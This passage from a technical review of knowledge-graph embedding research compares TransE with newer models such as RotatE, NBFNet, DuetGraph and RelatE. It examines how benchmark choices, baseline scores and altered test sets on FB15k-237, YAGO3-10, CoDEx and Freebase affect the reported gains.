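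To avoid inventing false triples, Pezeshkpour and his co-authors had people check predictions made by models. They took 1,000 test triples from YAGO3-10, leaving out the relation "is affiliated to" because it has a near-duplicate, and collected the ten heads and tails ranked highest by RotatE and TuckER. Automatic checks settled the clear cases, and paid workers looked up the rest on Wikipedia and Google. Of the 28,364 triples, 2,976 were true. To check the labels, they mixed in 100 known facts, and the workers marked 96 as true.

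The models could barely separate the true triples from the false ones. Of the triples TuckER accepted, 14.4% were true, compared with 11.6% for DistMult and 10.9% for RotatE. The figure was 11.8% for a baseline that accepts any triple whose entities have suitable types, and 10.6% for random guessing. RotatE did worse than DistMult here, although its MRR on YAGO3-10 was higher (0.471 against 0.409).

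Plain accuracy is uninformative on this dataset, because a model that rejected every candidate would be right 89.5% of the time. The choice of candidates also puts RotatE and TuckER at a disadvantage, since they were tested on their own highest-ranked errors, while DistMult was tested on errors from other models. The comparison with the type baseline is therefore more informative than the ranking of the three models. Near the top of their lists, where a curator would look, all three did little better than a baseline that only predicts what type of entity fits.

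### Four tests on the full Freebase

In 2025, Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues included TransE in the comparison again and ran four kinds of test on the same data: link prediction, pair ranking, classification and property prediction, which they introduced. In property prediction, the model ranks relations by how likely a given entity is to have them, for example whether a person should have a spouse or a film a director. The table shows results for the version with concatenated relations and no inverse triples. Pair ranking is measured by MAP@100, which is higher when more of the 100 top-ranked pairs are correct and when the correct pairs come earlier in the list.

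| Model | Link prediction, MRR | Pair ranking, MAP@100 | Property prediction, MRR | Classification, wrong tails of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 60% |
| DistMult | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 61% |
| ComplEx | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 62% |
| RotatE | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 62% |

RotatE leads or shares the lead throughout, but TransE's position varies. It is slightly ahead of DistMult in pair ranking, within two points of the others in classification, and far behind in property prediction. Training may partly explain the weak property scores. These models mostly learn by comparing triples that share a relation, so training does not make their scores comparable across relations. But this applies to all four models, so it does not explain why TransE does worst.

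Classification was much easier when the wrong tail had a different type from the right one, with accuracy between 90% and 95%, compared with 60 to 62% for tails of the same type. The authors conclude that the models mainly learn which types go together. That fits the results on YAGO3-10, but the test probably overstates the problem because each wrong tail of the same type was the highest-ranked one that did not form a known triple, which is where a true but missing fact would turn up.

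How the data represent facts with more than two entities also affects how the models rank. Averaged over all relations, every model scored 0.07 to 0.10 higher in MRR on the version with concatenated relations than on the one with mediator nodes. Within the first version, the concatenated relations were easier than the ordinary ones. TransE scored 0.90 on the concatenated relations and 0.60 on the ordinary ones, and RotatE scored 0.92 and 0.76. On the corresponding relations in the version with mediator nodes, DistMult scored 0.77, ComplEx 0.80 and RotatE 0.88, all lower than on the concatenated relations, but TransE rose to 0.96, the highest score.

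Scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable, because one tests links between an award and a film and the other tests links between an award and a nomination node. But most relations in FB15k-237 are concatenated, so they skip such nodes. The dataset's ranking of models therefore partly reflects how well they predict shortcuts that Freebase's users would not have seen as separate facts, and TransE's rank could be different if the nodes had been kept.

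## How far newer methods beat TransE on cleaned benchmarks

Some newer methods beat TransE on FB15k-237 by much more than its successors did. *DuetGraph* (Li, Ding and Xie, 2025) reports an MRR of 0.453 for a neural network that combines evidence along paths through the graph. The best-trained TransE, from the appendix to the RotatE paper, reached 0.333.

Embedding models have improved much less. The large ComplEx model that Lacroix et al. trained in 2018 scored 0.370, and later scoring functions have not clearly improved on it. HousE, a 2022 model that builds relations from reflections, scores 0.361 in the DuetGraph paper's table. *Is Architectural Complexity Overrated?* (Chakraborty, Dahal et al., 2025) reports 0.339 for RelatE, a deliberately simple model.

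| Method | Type | MRR on FB15k-237 | Lead over TransE at 0.333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelatE, 2025 | Embedding | 0.339 | +0.006 |
| HousE, 2022 | Embedding | 0.361 | +0.028 |
| Large ComplEx, 2018 | Embedding | 0.370 | +0.037 |
| NBFNet, 2021 | Paths | 0.415 | +0.082 |
| KnowFormer, 2024 | Paths and attention | 0.430 | +0.097 |
| DuetGraph, 2025 | Paths and attention | 0.453 | +0.120 |

Against LibKGE's TransE, at 0.313, every lead would be 0.020 larger.

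An independent comparison also found a gap between the two types of model. In *Oracle, will I ever learn?*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) trained 20 copies of each model with different random seeds, using LibKGE's settings for the older embedding models and the original settings for NBFNet. TransE averaged 0.31, RotatE 0.33, ComplEx 0.35, RESCAL 0.36 and NBFNet 0.41. Scores hardly varied between seeds, so NBFNet's lead of about 0.10 over TransE is not due to a lucky seed.

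In *Recipe-Controlled Decoder Audit for Structural Knowledge-Graph Completion*, Shan and Luo (2026) report 0.406 for an ordinary ComplEx with a vector length of only 200, but do not explain why this is so far above earlier scores. Ranking only tails would raise a score on FB15k-237 by roughly this much, but they describe their evaluation as standard. Without a replication, this is weak evidence that embedding models have caught up with NBFNet.

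### Reasoning over paths

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Bellman-Ford Networks*, introduced NBFNet, which learns no entity vectors. To answer (Pearl Harbor, language, ?), where Pearl Harbor is the film, it places a vector for the relation "language" on the film and zeros on every other entity. In each of six rounds, every entity then collects messages from its neighbours:

hᵥ⁽ᵗ⁾ = AGGREGATE( hᵥ⁽⁰⁾ and MESSAGE(hₓ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, w) for every triple (x, r, v) )

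Here v is the entity being updated, x is a neighbour, and w is a vector that depends on both the linking relation r and the relation in the question. After six rounds, each entity's vector summarises the paths of up to six steps from the film to that entity, and a small network turns the vector into a score. One path that supported the answer "Japanese" went from the film to an actor, then to the actor's nationality, Japan, and then to Japan's official language.

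NBFNet's score depends heavily on path length. It scored 0.345 with two rounds of message passing, about the same as a well-tuned ComplEx, 0.409 with four rounds, and 0.416 with eight. The message function matters less, provided that the messages are combined well. With the best aggregation method, NBFNet reached 0.383 using TransE's addition, above any standalone TransE, and 0.415 using DistMult's multiplication. TransE's idea of translation is thus still useful inside a stronger architecture, but most of NBFNet's gain comes from combining paths.

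Using paths or rules is not enough by itself to beat TransE. In the experiments of Méroué and colleagues, three other methods that do so all scored lower than TransE (0.25 for AnyBURL, 0.21 for NeuralLP and 0.17 for MINERVA). MINERVA's original code trains only for tail prediction, which probably lowered its score when they also tested it on head prediction.

NBFNet improves on TransE for every type of relation. Weighting Zhu and colleagues' results by the number of test triples of each type gives NBFNet a lead of about 0.11 for predicting heads and 0.10 for predicting tails. Many-to-many relations make up 72% of the test set and account for about 84% of the total gain. NBFNet has 3 million parameters in the same comparison, compared with TransE's 30 million, but it has to pass messages through the graph for each query. It took 4 minutes to process the test set, while an older graph network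 that computes entity vectors once took 18 seconds.

Zhu and colleagues train NBFNet in a way that suits FB15k-237 unusually well. They hide links that directly join the two entities in a training question, so that the model has to find longer paths. Because of Toutanova and Chen's direct-link filter, the two entities in a test question also have no direct link in the training graph. NBFNet therefore trains under test conditions and may learn to rule out directly linked entities. TransE's usual training has no such step, and it is unclear how much of NBFNet's lead comes from this difference.

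DuetGraph runs an attention network alongside a message-passing network and mixes their outputs with a learned weight. Attention lets every entity draw directly on every other entity. A separate model, HousE in the best version, first divides the candidates into a small group of likely answers and a large group of unlikely ones. DuetGraph then picks its answer from the likely group unless its top choice from the unlikely group scores higher by more than a set threshold.

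Without HousE's first pass, DuetGraph scored 0.437, so about 0.016 of its result comes from combining two trained models, whereas TransE's 0.333 comes from a single model. To see how much combinations could gain, Méroué and colleagues took the best rank that any of a model's 20 copies gave each correct answer. TransE's MRR rose from 0.31 to 0.45 and NBFNet's from 0.41 to 0.58. A real system couldn't reach these scores this way, because choosing the best copy for each question requires knowing the answer, and taking the best of 20 attempts also rewards luck. Still, different copies of TransE evidently get different questions right. For roughly a third of the questions, no copy of any model ranked the right answer first.

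### Which TransE score gets printed

Recent papers report quite different scores for TransE on FB15k-237. Zhu and colleagues use 0.294 and cite the RotatE paper, which copied that number from the ConvKB paper. Chakraborty and colleagues also cite the RotatE paper, but use 0.332 from its appendix. Li, Ding and Xie report 0.330.

| Method | TransE score printed | Lead as printed | Lead over 0.294 | Lead over 0.333 |
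|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBFNet | 0.294 | +0.121 | +0.121 | +0.082 |
| DuetGraph | 0.330 | +0.123 | +0.159 | +0.120 |
| RelatE | 0.332 | +0.007 | +0.045 | +0.006 |

The printed results give NBFNet and DuetGraph almost the same lead over TransE, although DuetGraph's MRR is 0.038 higher. Whether RelatE shows an improvement worth reporting depends on which TransE score is used as the baseline. Against 0.294, its lead would be 0.045, almost identical to RotatE's lead in the RotatE paper's main results.

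The NBFNet paper itself contains evidence of a better TransE. The TransE scores it reports by relation type, weighted by the number of test triples, imply an overall MRR of about 0.306. The paper also reports MRRs of 0.241 for DistMult and 0.247 for ComplEx, about 0.1 below what Ruffinelli and colleagues had obtained a year earlier. These old numbers exaggerate NBFNet's improvement, but NBFNet still beats the large ComplEx by 0.045.

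### RelatE and the case for simple models

RelatE gives each entity and relation two vectors of ordinary real numbers, a phase and a modulus. The phase part applies TransE's translation to angles, and the modulus part rescales the head and compares it with the tail:

phase mismatch = Σ |sin((hᵢ + rᵢ − tᵢ) / 2)|

modulus mismatch = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ(rᵢ + bᵢ) − tᵢ(1 − bᵢ)|

The letters stand for phases in the first formula and moduli in the second. The model also learns the numbers w and b for each relation. The score is a constant minus a weighted sum of the two mismatches, with weights learned for each relation. On FB15k-237, Chakraborty and colleagues trained for up to 200,000 steps, using vectors of length 768 and 1,024 false triples per true one, weighted as in the RotatE paper.

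RelatE's MRR of 0.339 is nearly the same as RotatE's 0.338, and its Hits@10 of 53.1% is identical to TransE's. When false triples were weighted equally in training, RelatE's MRR was 0.336, while RotatE's dropped to 0.297, so RelatE depends less on how false triples are weighted. It also trained about 24% faster than RotatE and used 22% less memory. The efficiency comparison leaves out TransE, which has a simpler scoring function than either.

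The results support a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. A simple real-valued model can match RotatE on FB15k-237, but a well-trained TransE nearly does so too. On WN18RR, RelatE's MRR was 0.239, about half of RotatE's 0.476. Chakraborty and colleagues excluded neural models, arguing that their complex architectures would confound the comparison. This is reasonable for studying scoring functions, but it cannot establish whether complexity is overrated. On FB15k-237, the neural models NBFNet and DuetGraph beat RelatE's MRR by 0.076 and 0.114.

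Some of the comparisons with other embedding models are also misleading. The paper's table lists DistMult at 0.343 and ComplEx at 0.348 among models with at least 2,000 dimensions. These scores match the ones that Ruffinelli and colleagues obtained with at most 512 numbers per vector, so both models beat RelatE with shorter vectors. On YAGO3-10, the paper claims the best result, 0.521, but lists ComplEx at only 0.360. According to Shan and Luo, the large ComplEx had reached about 0.58 there. (YAGO3-10 also still has its near-duplicate relations.)

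RelatE may also have been tuned more thoroughly than its rivals. Its final learning rate on FB15k-237 is lower than any value the paper lists for its search, and its final margin of 14 is not among the listed values. TransE's scores come from earlier papers. RelatE's lead is only 0.007, so even a little extra tuning could matter.

### Language models and changed tests

*LLM-Based Knowledge Graph Completion Combining Discrete Structural Coding with Similar Entity Information* (2026) introduced CoSC, which has the highest FB15k-237 score from a language-model method. Its MRR is 0.502, which would put it 0.169 ahead of the best TransE. In CoSC, a path-based model called AdaProp retrieves 20 candidates for each question. A language model then helps to reorder them, using information about similar entities and short codes that summarise the graph's structure.

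That margin is not meaningful, because CoSC appears to use a different test. Its test has 22,850 questions, while the standard one has 40,932. CoSC gets no credit for a question if "none of its correct entities" is among the 20 candidates, which suggests that a question can have several right answers. If so, the test probably merges questions that differ only in their answer and counts only the best-ranked answer. Suppose a film has two correct genres, which a model ranks 1st and 50th. The standard filtered test scores them separately, for an average of (1 + 1/49) / 2 = 0.51, while the merged question would score 1.

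AdaProp's own results also support this. On the standard test, its top ten contains the right answer for 58.5% of questions. In the CoSC experiments, its top 20 contains a right answer for 79.7%, a large increase for ten more candidates. Scoring AdaProp alone on the same 22,850 questions would isolate what the language model adds.

Other recent work changes the test in different ways:

- *Neural Structural Reasoner* (2026), which does not use a language model, ranks only tails. By the same weighting of Zhu and colleagues' results, TransE has an MRR of about 0.40 on tails and 0.21 on heads. A tails-only score for TransE would therefore look nearly as good as NBFNet's normal score.
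- *ViSR-KGC* (2026), which gives a vision-language model pictures and descriptions of the entities, keeps only test triples with a single correct answer. Filtered metrics already deal with multiple answers, so this mainly changes which questions count.
- *OMNIA* (2026) hides a fifth of the data and uses a language model to help recover it, instead of using the standard test set.

None of these scores is directly comparable with TransE's 0.333, though each test may be sensible for its purpose. The leaky datasets are also still in use. *CORE* (2026), which introduces another embedding model, reports results on FB15k and WN18 as well as on their cleaned versions.

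Even on an identical test, TransE and a pretrained language model would not be using the same information. TransE uses only the training triples, while a language model has also learned from text what the names mean. Toutanova and Chen found that adding sentences from web pages doubled the MRR on the questions those sentences covered. Using text is legitimate in a real system, but if a language model beats TransE because of it, the result is little evidence that the model reasons better over the graph.

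Pretraining raises a more serious problem for large language models, because many of the test answers were probably in their pretraining data. FB15k-237 consists largely of public facts about films, actors and awards. Removing inverse triples from the training set does not remove web pages that name a film's director from the pretraining data. MRR alone cannot show whether a model inferred an answer or memorized it.

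Whether this counts as test leakage depends on how the model will be used. If a curator wants to copy well-known facts into a database, a model that has memorized them is helpful. If the missing facts are obscure or new, memorized answers about famous films overstate how well the model will do. Replacing names with arbitrary codes would prevent the model from using memorized facts, but it would also remove the legitimate information in the names. A test on facts that became true after the model's pretraining would be cleaner, because the model could not have memorized them but could still use the names.

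### CoDEx

Safavi and Koutra (2020) built the three *CoDEx* datasets from Wikidata, the knowledge graph that replaced Freebase. They wanted a harder test than FB15k-237, with more varied content. They collected facts from 13 domains and kept entities with at least 15, 10 or 5 links for the small, medium and large versions. To limit leakage, they removed any relation that shared more than half of its entity pairs with another relation, in either direction. This threshold is much stricter than the 97% used for FB15k-237, but they did not apply a direct-link filter.

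The medium version, CoDEx-M, has 206,000 triples and is the closest in size to FB15k-237. A model that ranks answers by frequency alone scores 0.135 on CoDEx-M and 0.236 on FB15k-237, partly because 16% of FB15k-237's test triples have relations in which a single entity fills at least half of the head or tail slots, such as "male" for gender. On CoDEx-M the share is 1.3%.

Safavi and Koutra tuned five models with LibKGE and obtained these MRRs:

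| Model | CoDEx-S | CoDEx-M | CoDEx-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.354 | 0.303 | 0.187 |
| RESCAL | 0.404 | 0.317 | 0.304 |
| ConvE | 0.444 | 0.318 | 0.303 |
| TuckER | 0.444 | 0.328 | 0.309 |
| ComplEx | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.294 |

ComplEx leads TransE by 0.034 on CoDEx-M and by 0.035 on FB15k-237 in LibKGE. The small margins are therefore not due only to FB15k-237 or to how often its common entities occur. TransE also beats the frequency model by more on CoDEx-M (0.168) than on FB15k-237 (0.077).

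ComplEx's larger lead on CoDEx-S comes mainly from symmetric relations, which account for 17.5% of the triples. On the most common one, diplomatic relations between countries, ComplEx scored 0.859 and TransE 0.281. If the same gap held for all symmetric triples, it would explain about 0.10 of the overall lead of 0.111. A random split that puts 90% of triples in the training set will usually put the reverse of a symmetric test triple there too, much as in WN18RR, though Safavi and Koutra regard symmetry as a pattern worth testing.

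CoDEx-L provides stronger evidence for the successors. Only 3.3% of its triples are symmetric, yet all four other models lead TransE by more than 0.10 in MRR, and TransE's Hits@10 is 31.7% against 43.0% for TuckER. Safavi and Koutra link TuckER's result to facts that follow from two or three others, which are common in CoDEx-L. This does not explain TransE's weak result, because TransE can naturally represent such chains by adding relation vectors. Limited computing power also meant that the hyperparameter search varied between datasets, so TransE may have been less well tuned on CoDEx-L, the largest one.

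Safavi and Koutra also tested whether models could recognise plausible falsehoods, such as that Chopin was a conductor, after checking by hand that the statements were false. TransE came last on both versions of CoDEx that include this test, but by small margins. On CoDEx-M, it classified 79.7% of the triples correctly, compared with 81.8% to 82.6% for the other models.

The advantage of path-based models may carry over less well. On CoDEx-S, Méroué and colleagues measured 0.36 for NBFNet, 0.35 for TransE and 0.46 for ComplEx. They reused NBFNet's settings from FB15k-237, so its score is not a fair measure of what it can do on CoDEx-S. If those settings included hiding direct links during training, NBFNet would have learned to ignore the reversed triples that answer CoDEx-S's symmetric questions. Testing a tuned NBFNet on CoDEx-M would be much better.

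Shan and Luo found a similar reversal for a simpler graph network that computes entity vectors for ComplEx. The network raised ComplEx's MRR by 0.014 on FB15k-237 but lowered it by 0.049 on CoDEx-M and 0.061 on CoDEx-L. Their absolute scores are again surprisingly high (ComplEx alone scores 0.538 on CoDEx-M), but the differences between models they trained the same way are easier to trust.

### The full Freebase without inverse triples

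RotatE's advantage over TransE on the cleaned versions of the full Freebase is doubtful. RotatE has an MRR of 0.80 against TransE's 0.67 on the version with concatenated relations. But in the breakdown by subject in Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues' 2025 paper, TransE has the highest score of the four models in 11 of the 12 largest domains, including film (0.943 against RotatE's 0.871) and people (0.853 against 0.659). RotatE is ahead only in music, by 0.819 to 0.752.

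TransE's overall score of 0.67 is hard to reconcile with its scores by domain, which average about 0.80 when weighted by domain size, the same as RotatE's. The weighting already accounts for music, which makes up over 60% of the triples, and the domains together cover nearly 95% of the triples about real-world subjects. For the other three models, the weighted averages are within 0.01 of the overall scores. Either TransE's overall score or its scores by domain must be wrong. Until someone reruns TransE, results on this dataset can't show whether RotatE's lead grows on a large, cleaned graph.
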